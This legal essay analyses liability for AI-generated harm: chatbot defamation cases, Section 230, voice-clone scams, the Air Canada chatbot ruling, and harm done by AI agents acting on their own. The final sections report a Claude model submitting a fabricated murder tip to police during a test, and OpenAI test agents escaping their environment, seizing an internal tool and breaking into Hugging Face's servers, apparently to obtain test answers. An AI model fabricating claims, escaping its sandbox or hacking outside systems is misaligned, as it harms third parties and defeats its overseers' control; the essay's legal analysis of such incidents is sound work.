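In defamation law, publishing a statement means conveying it to at least one person other than the plaintiff. If Starbuck types his own name into a chatbot and reads that he is a criminal, that answer alone does not defame him. Courts can presume that some subscriber read a newspaper article, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, usually in private, and the next user may get a different one. The victim may never learn of a false answer given to someone else.

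Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements about him and that two unnamed people asked him about accusations they had seen. He also cites an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was relying on a chatbot he accuses of constant fabrication. Judge Adams let the allegation stand because a Delaware complaint need only show that success is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility test in federal courts.

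The figure is probably worthless as evidence, because a language model does not normally have access to a count of other people's conversations and can invent a number just as it can invent a criminal conviction. Google's records would be far more useful, and Starbuck may get access to them through discovery. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two people could become a problem later. Wolf River is in a better position because its customers told it what they had read.

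### Negligence, actual malice and whose mind counts

Publishers of false and damaging statements once faced something close to strict liability. The Supreme Court ended that by reading the First Amendment to require fault, and courts have applied the same rules to AI companies without settling whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Lawyers call this kind of mental requirement scienter. Actual malice must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

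Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The court said this amounted to strict liability, since OpenAI could have avoided liability only by keeping ChatGPT off the market, however careful it was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this testimony.

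The Hand formula supports part of this reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that paying a person to check an answer costs $5, and that one answer in a million does $10,000 of damage to somebody's reputation. The expected harm per answer is one cent, so reasonable care does not require the check. But there may be cheaper precautions, such as software that compares any accusation of crime against a named person with the cited source and withholds accusations the source does not contain. A plaintiff could supply the evidence that Walters lacked by proving that such a filter was inexpensive and effective.

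The comparison with industry practice also has a weakness because, as the post on Eric Goldman's blog observes, OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which the court judged it, and smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. In 1932, in another case about tugs, Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. Most tug owners had not yet fitted radios that would have warned them of a storm. An expert who could show that every chatbot developer had neglected an available precaution might persuade a court to follow that reasoning.

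In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice standard, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, and earlier articles in its own files contradicted the advertisement. The Supreme Court held that these articles did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the plaintiff had to show the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing it. By the same logic, a chatbot developer does not know that an answer is false merely because the correct facts are somewhere in the chatbot's training data.

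At a newspaper, the people whose knowledge matters are the reporter and the editor. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so the plaintiff has to look for someone who knew what the system was likely to produce. That might be an engineer who tested it, a manager who saw complaints and did nothing, or a lawyer who received a letter. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show what the people responsible for its AI knew. Judge Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside that group, especially since running such tools is "certainly a team effort", and she left the question for discovery.

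Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, partly because what such tools can do is "not yet universally understood". The theory has the same defect as the user count, because a model can generate a confession unsupported by anything its engineers did, and repeated questioning can easily produce one. The two letters Starbuck's lawyers sent Google in the summer of 2025 are a much more promising basis for his case.

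### Damage

Under the doctrine of defamation per se, many states presume harm from especially damaging accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime. For statements on matters of public concern, however, the Constitution allows presumed or punitive damages only with proof of actual malice. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

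Google argues that Tennessee law, which does not presume damages, applies to Starbuck. Judge Adams did not need to decide whether it does, because she found his allegations sufficient under either state's law. He had described specific fears for his family's safety, which could amount to emotional distress.

Wolf River has the clearest losses. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the accusation, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that it was false. The Volokh Conspiracy considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River can point to such losses and does not appear to be a public figure. The total will still be hard to prove. A letter served with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 the company's estimate was between $110 million and $210 million. The specific cancellations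 in the complaint total hundreds of thousands of dollars. To recover the rest, Wolf River will have to show how many customers never called because of what Google displayed, rather than because of high prices or a competitor's advertising.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when courts disagreed about whether an online service was liable for its users' posts. It bars courts from treating such a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a forum user falsely wrote that Starbuck was a convicted criminal, Starbuck could sue the user but generally not the forum. The protection does not cover anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information.

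An AI company would have to argue that a chatbot's answer comes from other people because the model learned from their writing, may be summarising their web pages, and responds to a user's request. Some precedent supports reading Section 230 broadly. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that Google's search results showed his name next to the words "indecency with a child". The words belonged to a different case listed just before his, and Google's software had run the two together in a short excerpt. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. Like those excerpts, AI Overviews condense other people's pages automatically.

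But every word in that excerpt came from the page itself. In the Wolf River case, the company says nobody had written that the attorney general had sued it before Google's software generated the claim. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a website loses its Section 230 immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and inventing an accusation seems to be a clear example. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected, though his remark is not binding. The law professor Eugene Volokh also argues that Section 230 does not protect generated content, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026).

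Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* settles whether Section 230 protects a company when its model makes up an accusation, and no court seems to have squarely decided the question. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's case rested on publication, actual malice and damages, and Judge Adams's opinion does not discuss Section 230. Google may have thought a Section 230 defense was unlikely to succeed, because it would have had to identify someone else who supplied the accusations.

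The immunity defence should be stronger when a chatbot accurately summarises a false newspaper article. Immunity would matter a great deal in such cases, because ordinary defamation law makes people who repeat a libel liable along with its author. A court could reasonably protect accurate summaries but not claims the chatbot made up. That would also give companies a reason to make their chatbots' answers reflect their sources accurately.

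### The German ruling on AI Overviews

German judges have gone further than American ones in treating an AI summary as the company's own statement. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It had mixed in information about unrelated firms, and its first cited source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary, both of which sued.

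On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted a preliminary injunction against Google. German law treats a search engine that merely links to other people's pages as an indirect contributor, which has to act only once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. But the court held Google directly responsible for its AI overview, because the system had arranged the material under its own headings, given advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

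Google argued that users could check the links. The judges compared the overview with a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article corrects it. They added that if users had to verify every overview, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. They also worried that victims would have no remedy, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages for an accusation those owners had not made.

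The publishers did not need to prove fault because they sought an injunction, not damages. For most of the factual accusations, Google also had to offer evidence that they were true, whereas in an American libel case the plaintiff normally has to prove that a statement is false. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims. But the court refused to ban a statement that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

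Foo (2026) reported on 12 June, in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, that Google would appeal. Google says in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general.

Other German courts have not all agreed. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a pattern in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, where courts have accepted similar liability under different branches of law. But on 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other people's websites. The German law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and warns that the Munich approach could make companies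 remove too much. The Berlin court's reasoning fits summaries that reflect their sources, but it is much less persuasive when a summary makes an accusation that appears in none of them. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may settle part of the disagreement.

### Whether notice creates a workable duty to correct

A rule based on notice would spare companies from checking every answer but require them to act once somebody reports a specific error. American law already contains much of this rule, because notice affects both levels of fault. In the earlier example, reading each answer was not worth $5. Suppose instead that investigating a complaint costs $300, and that an uncorrected false answer has a 20% chance of recurring and doing $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $2,000, which exceeds the cost of investigating,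 so ignoring the complaint is negligent. For a public figure, a complaint that explains why a statement is false can help prove that the company knew it was false.

Notice should matter more for a chatbot than for a printed newspaper. Courts judge actual malice at the time of publication, so a letter that arrives after the newspaper has gone out usually comes too late to prove it, but a chatbot produces a new statement each time someone asks. All 22 statements in Starbuck's complaint came after his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025. But nobody has yet shown the court what the letters said, and if they complained about different accusations, they are weaker evidence that Google knew these were false. Google said publicly that his complaints mostly concerned errors by its older chatbot, Bard, which it had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated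 false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

Keene's case shows how difficult it can be to define the error. He says he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again said he was serving life without parole. If he can prove this, Google failed to stop a falsehood he had reported from recurring. But his amended complaint also objects to newer descriptions, including "successful drug/gun dealer" and "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google could know he is not a murderer without knowing that "kingpin" is wrong. Repeated inventions about the same person might still show recklessness, particularly if the company chose not to investigate. But *Walters* suggests that merely knowing the system makes mistakes is not enough.

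The Munich court was willing to consider that Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, but it would not limit this duty to obvious violations. Google could compare the overview with the pages it cited, without contacting their owners. The publishers had complained on 2 February 2026, first by letter and email and then, as Google directed, through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text had changed by the hearing, but the court still issued the injunction because the algorithm might produce the old claims again.

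That check is feasible for AI Overviews, which cite their sources. It is harder for a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because there may be no page to compare with the answer and no single stored sentence to delete. Developers can instead block a name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when asked to write certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a block stops the libel, but it also suppresses accurate information and affects everyone else with the same name.

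People could also use a notice rule to remove true statements about themselves. A builder whom the attorney general really had sued could ask Google to remove that fact, and Google would have the same incentive to remove too much that platforms would have under the NO FAKES bill. Requiring complainants to identify the statement and explain why it is false would reduce this problem, as would letting the company keep any claim that a reliable source supports. A notice rule would still help only people who find out what a chatbot has been telling others, and Wolf River's first sign of the false statements was the cancelled contracts.

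## Claims over scams and deception carried out with AI

Fraud law protects people who lose money by acting on a false statement they believed, whereas defamation law protects the person the statement describes. Someone tricked by a criminal with a cloned voice has a very strong fraud claim against that criminal, but usually cannot find the criminal. In practice, the victim's compensation therefore usually depends on whether anyone else involved has to pay.

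### Fraud and negligent misrepresentation

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff suing for fraud generally has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a false representation about something important.
2. The defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true (scienter).
3. The defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on it.
4. The plaintiff did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
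5. The plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

Many states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud. In federal court, the complaint must also describe the fraud in detail, including who made the false statement and when.

Negligent misrepresentation covers a business or professional who carelessly gives false information to people who rely on it, such as an accountant who overstates a company's profits in a report prepared for a lender. It does not require scienter. One careless statement could cost thousands of readers money, so courts usually limit the claim to the people the information was meant for. Some states, including New York, also require a special relationship between the two sides.

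### The scammer

In a hypothetical case, a retired man gets a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice. She is crying and says she has hit a pedestrian and needs $9,000 for bail. He sends the money through his banking app to an account in a stranger's name. The caller had used a cheap subscription to a cloning service to copy the daughter's voice from a video she posted online.

The caller is clearly liable for fraud. He might argue that a careful father would have phoned his daughter first, but courts rarely excuse a deliberate liar because the victim was too trusting. The father may have a second claim under the federal law on robocalls, which allows at least $500 in damages per illegal call. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this law covers AI-generated voices.

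Neither claim is worth much if the caller used a false name and lives abroad. The owner of the receiving account may be easier to find, but is often a "money mule", someone who lets criminals move funds through their account and has little money of their own.

The cloning company has money and a known address, but it told the father nothing and did not know the call was a lie. To recover damages from the company, he has to show that it either aided the fraud or carelessly made it possible.

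### Aiding and abetting

A person who helps someone else commit a tort can be liable for it. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court explained how much the helper has to know. An ISIS gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that for years the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

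The Court used a test with three elements. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused injury, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in illegal or tortious activity, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted that act. The family's allegations met the first two elements but not the third. The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and the family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court added that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa. A plaintiff who mainly complains that the defendant failed to act needs strong evidence of both.

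A cloning company surely knows that some of its subscribers are criminals, as every email provider does, but the father would need evidence that it knew what this subscriber was doing. The Court reasoned that without this requirement, communications companies would be liable for all sorts of wrongdoing merely because they knew wrongdoers used their services.

*Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so it does not bind state courts in ordinary fraud cases. But the Court took its approach from the common law, and many state courts already required actual knowledge of the specific wrong, for instance when investors sued a swindler's bank. In 2025 the Court applied *Taamneh* to Mexico's suit accusing gun manufacturers of supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. It again found that the complaint did not describe the defendants knowingly taking part in particular crimes.

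The father has some arguments that the family in *Taamneh* lacked. The cloning company's software produced the deceptive audio, which is more direct help than hosting a video. The company could also have read the script. If its filters flagged a tearful request for bail money and it released the audio anyway, or if earlier victims had complained about the same account, he could plausibly argue that the company knew about the scam. However, a company that never checks scripts or complaints is harder to sue on this theory than one that checks and makes a mistake. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but a company that never set up a review process may not have been deliberately blind.

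### Negligently enabling a crime

A negligence claim does not require actual knowledge. The father would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates.

Duty is probably the hardest part, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Courts make exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or when its own conduct created the danger. Judges have disagreed about duty in identity theft cases. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's highest court refused to recognise a tort of "negligent enablement of imposter fraud" against banks that had issued credit cards to an impostor. The court accepted that the harm was foreseeable but found no duty because the victim was not the banks' customer. In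 *Wolfe v. MBNA America Bank* (2007), a federal judge in Tennessee let a similar claim proceed, reasoning that a bank should take reasonable steps to verify an application before it issues a card. A cloning company that does not check for consent is in much the same position as these banks.

The father also lost only money, and negligence law often doesn't compensate financial loss without physical injury or property damage. This is called the economic loss rule, and its exceptions differ by state.

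The plaintiff must also prove causation. The scammer's crime does not automatically excuse the company, since fraud is the risk that a consent check is supposed to reduce. But the company could argue that if a check had stopped the scammer, he would have used a competitor or free software on his own computer. Every company in the market could make this argument, and it gets stronger as free tools improve.

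No US court appears to have held a voice-cloning company liable to a scam victim. Most suits against voice companies have come from people who, like Lehrman and Sage, say that a company copied their voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers some toolmakers, but it protects the person imitated rather than anyone deceived by the imitation.

### Which precautions were available

The father would also have to show what the company should have done differently. He could point to tests published in March 2025 by Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, which tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio using products from six companies. Four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, and only required the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript asked the speaker to record a consent statement,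 and Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for a user's first clone. Consumer Reports also recommended collecting payment details so that investigators could trace users, watermarking the audio, and blocking phrases common in scams.

This is good evidence that consent checks were technically and commercially feasible, because two companies already sold products with them. A plaintiff could use it to argue that the other four were careless even though they were following the more common practice. It is weaker evidence of how many scams such checks prevent. The companies may also have changed their products since, so a plaintiff would need evidence about the particular service on the day the scammer used it.

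Under the Hand formula, reasonable care also depends on how much harm the checks would prevent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, says people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That figure covers all imposter scams, whether or not they used AI.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, so the total does not measure impersonation. Distress calls with cloned voices, like the one in the example, accounted for just over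 $5 million.

The case for requiring a consent check before a voice is cloned is fairly good, but the official figures alone do not prove it. A cloning company could point out that if a check cost $1 per voice, $5 million would pay for only five million checks, and the industry may well clone more voices than that in a year. But the FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Many victims report nothing, and those who never learn that the voice was fake have no reason to mention AI. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that all consumer fraud in 2024 may have cost as much as $195.9 billion, over fifteen times the reported amount. An automated check might also cost far less than $1, and it would help prevent other harms, such as the unauthorised sale of an actor's voice.

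### Banks and platforms

Scam victims lost more money through bank payments in 2025 than through any other payment method, according to The Spokesman-Review. Federal law generally requires a bank to refund an electronic transfer that a thief makes from a customer's account, but usually not one that a scammer tricks the customer into making.

The receiving bank is also hard to sue. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a company sent more than $550,000 to a scammer after receiving false payment details by email. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account, and nobody reviewed the warnings about mismatches that the credit union's software had produced. A federal appeals court still ruled for the credit union because the credit union did not actually know about the mismatch. As with cloning companies, the knowledge requirement gives banks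 little reason to look for problems.

Britain has moved much of this loss onto banks. Since October 2024, they have generally had to reimburse consumers who are tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, unless the consumer was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. In the example, the father would probably get most or all of his money back without finding the scammer or proving that either bank was careless. The rule also gives banks a strong incentive to stop suspicious payments, though they will delay some legitimate ones too.

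Companies that carry the scammer's messages have further protection. Scams that began on social media cost victims more than $2.1 billion in 2025, according to Quartz, but Section 230 often blocks claims over what users post or send. Telephone companies are easier to hold responsible when a regulation gives them a specific duty. In 2024 a political consultant used calls with a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC alleged that Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had not properly verified the caller information, and the company agreed to settle by paying $1 million to the government rather than to the people who received the calls.

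The SCAM Act, a bill in Congress, would require platforms to take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements that they are paid to show. Another bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would forbid using AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud. As of August 2026, neither bill had moved past introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The SCAM Act would cover companies that victims can find, while the AI Fraud Accountability Act is aimed mainly at scammers, who are already liable.

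### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Sometimes an AI system misleads a person even though nobody intended to deceive them. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give such refunds after travel, as another page on its site explained. Moffatt bought a ticket and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

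Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had caused him to pay more than he should have. A fraud claim would have been unsuitable, because nobody at Air Canada had set out to mislead him.

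Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since he had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

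He received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Still, the reasoning is persuasive when a business offers a chatbot to its own customers and encourages them to rely on it. It applies less easily to a general chatbot that gives a stranger bad advice about another company's fares, particularly in American states that require a special relationship. The amount is too small to change an airline's behaviour unless many customers claim or a regulator acts.

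### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

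The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

The tip was plainly false, but it has almost nothing else that a fraud claim requires:

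| Element | Voice-clone scam | Air Canada's chatbot | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| False representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scienter | The scammer knew | No evidence that anyone knew | No evidence that anyone knew |
| Intent to induce reliance | Yes | The airline wanted customers to use its answers | No evidence that any person intended it |
| Justified reliance | Probably | Yes | None |
| Loss | $9,000 | C$650.88 | None reported |

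The last two gaps were largely due to luck, since a better-written tip might have got past the spam filter. The lack of scienter is a deeper problem, because a company knows what its employees know, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. The model had no memory of seeing anyone, but courts have no established way to treat a model's internal state as the company's knowledge. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

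Negligence fits better. At almost no cost, Anthropic could have forbidden the model to submit forms or could have run the test on copies of webpages. But the claim lacks an injury. Even if detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city might not recover their wages, because many courts do not let governments sue for the cost of ordinary public services unless a statute allows it.

If the model had instead named an innocent neighbour and the police had arrested him, he could sue Anthropic for defamation or negligence. Anthropic might respond that many states protect people who make honest but mistaken reports to the police, so that witnesses are not afraid to come forward. That reason has little force when the report comes from software and the sighting never happened.

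In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the police tip among many other incidents. The groups want an injunction, so they do not have to prove fraud or calculate damages from the tip. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property of their own. The groups lost nothing when the model wrote to the police, so they will probably have to rely on other losses, such as staff time spent responding to the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court accepted such losses as a possible basis for this kind of suit in 2023.

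## Claims over harm done by an AI agent acting on its own

An AI agent sometimes causes harm that no one told it to cause, which lawyers and engineers loosely call "going rogue". The company that ran the agent is usually easier to find than a scammer with a cloned voice, and usually has more money. But many legal claims depend on what the defendant intended or knew, and the company may not have known what its agent was doing.

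### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a closed research environment, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which believes they were trying to get the answers to the test.

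The agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both Hugging Face and the owners of those datasets are therefore possible plaintiffs. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's account only if OpenAI meant its own customers.

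A court would also want to know what OpenAI knew before the attack. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sets out a timeline in its complaint, relying largely on OpenAI's own technical report and another by the research nonprofit METR. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that:

- by 26 May, agents had reached the internet from the test environment;
- on 26 June, they seized administrator control of an internal OpenAI tool;
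- on 5 July, OpenAI took that compromised tool offline;
- on 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests;
- on 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's report acknowledged that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the public evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack.

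These facts make a good case that OpenAI was careless and a much weaker case that it meant to hack anyone.

### Negligence: duty, breach and causation

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and this generally includes injuries to strangers. Courts can make exceptions for policy reasons. A voice-cloning company sued over a scam can rely on the usual rule that nobody has to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but OpenAI could not, because it created the danger itself by running the agents.

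To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to identify reasonable precautions that OpenAI failed to take. The stronger argument is that OpenAI, having removed the filters that normally make its model refuse, needed to isolate the agents properly and watch them closely. Removing the filters may be easier to defend, because a developer may have to test its model without them to learn how much damage it could do, and that knowledge benefits the public too.

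The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks especially hard to defend under the Hand formula. Before May, OpenAI could have argued that an escape was unlikely. By July, an escape was much more likely, because its agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal tool. The precaution was to wait until the environment was secure. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. If staff knew this before the attack, they had another reason to expect trouble.

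OpenAI would have two main defenses. First, a jury is supposed to judge the company by what it should have known at the time, and OpenAI wrote that some signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Second, OpenAI could argue that it followed industry practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes METR's testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions. But courts can find a whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tugs that lacked radios. Hugging Face generally could not use the stricter controls OpenAI adopted afterwards to prove negligence, because courts do not want to discourage companies from fixing problems.

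The harm must also have been foreseeable, but only in its general kind, not its exact details. The attack could therefore have been foreseeable even if it was, as OpenAI called it, an "unprecedented cyber incident". A company that tests software for its ability to hack can foresee that the software might hack someone. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI had also co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour. That helps Hugging Face, but general warnings have limited value because every AI developer knows that its models can misbehave, and *Walters* suggests that such knowledge alone does not make a company negligent. The specific events of May, June and July are much better evidence.

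Causation is unusually easy to prove here. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, and OpenAI has admitted its models were responsible. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents used leaked credentials and exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's systems processed datasets. In California, such fault can reduce the damages but does not defeat the claim.

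OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the section does not make them strictly liable.

### The economic loss rule

Hugging Face would have more trouble with the economic loss rule, which also makes it harder for scam victims who lost only money to recover damages. Courts adopted the rule partly because financial losses can spread almost without limit. A driver who carelessly wrecks a bridge has to pay for the bridge, but not for sales lost by shops across the river.

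In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses sued the gas company over the customers they lost while the residents were away. The court rejected the claim even though the losses were foreseeable. The court allows exceptions when the two sides have a special relationship. In 1979 it let a restaurant sue a contractor, hired by its landlord, that had taken too long to renovate the premises. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no comparable relationship that made OpenAI responsible for Hugging Face's profits.

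The rule would matter most if an attack shut Hugging Face down. If 1,000 of its customers each lost $2,000 in sales during the shutdown, the total would be $2 million, and probably none of them could recover its share from OpenAI for negligence. A company that expects to pay nothing for those losses has less reason to prevent them.

Hugging Face has a stronger claim than its customers would, because the agents took control of its servers. It could argue that cleaning the servers amounted to repairing damaged property. OpenAI could reply that copying code leaves the original intact, and that the main expense was the investigators' salaries. Courts have disagreed about whether altered or lost data counts as property damage. In 2003, a California appeals court held that a company whose database had crashed had not suffered a "physical" loss. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, but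 OpenAI would surely cite the case.

### Trespass and the hacking statutes

Two other kinds of claim seem at first to fit a break-in better. The first is trespass to chattels, the tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property, which courts have applied to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its workers. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor interfered with how they worked. Hugging Face has a better argument on this point than Intel did, since the agents took full control of at least one server.

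The bigger problem is intent. A person commits this tort by deliberately taking someone else's bicycle, even if she thinks it is hers. But if she fails to lock her own bicycle and it rolls into a parked car, she was careless but did not intend the contact. OpenAI's situation is closer to the second case, because it intended to run the test but apparently did not intend the agents to touch Hugging Face's computers.

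The same problem arises under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal law that also lets victims sue. The Act would solve Hugging Face's difficulty with financial loss, because a victim can sue after losing at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that total. However, most of its hacking provisions apply only to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The Act also specifically excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

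*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a program that did more than its author intended. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the United States. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required him to intend only the unauthorised access. That reasoning would help Hugging Face if OpenAI had sent its agents into outside computers and they had done more damage than it expected, but OpenAI apparently did not intend the access either.

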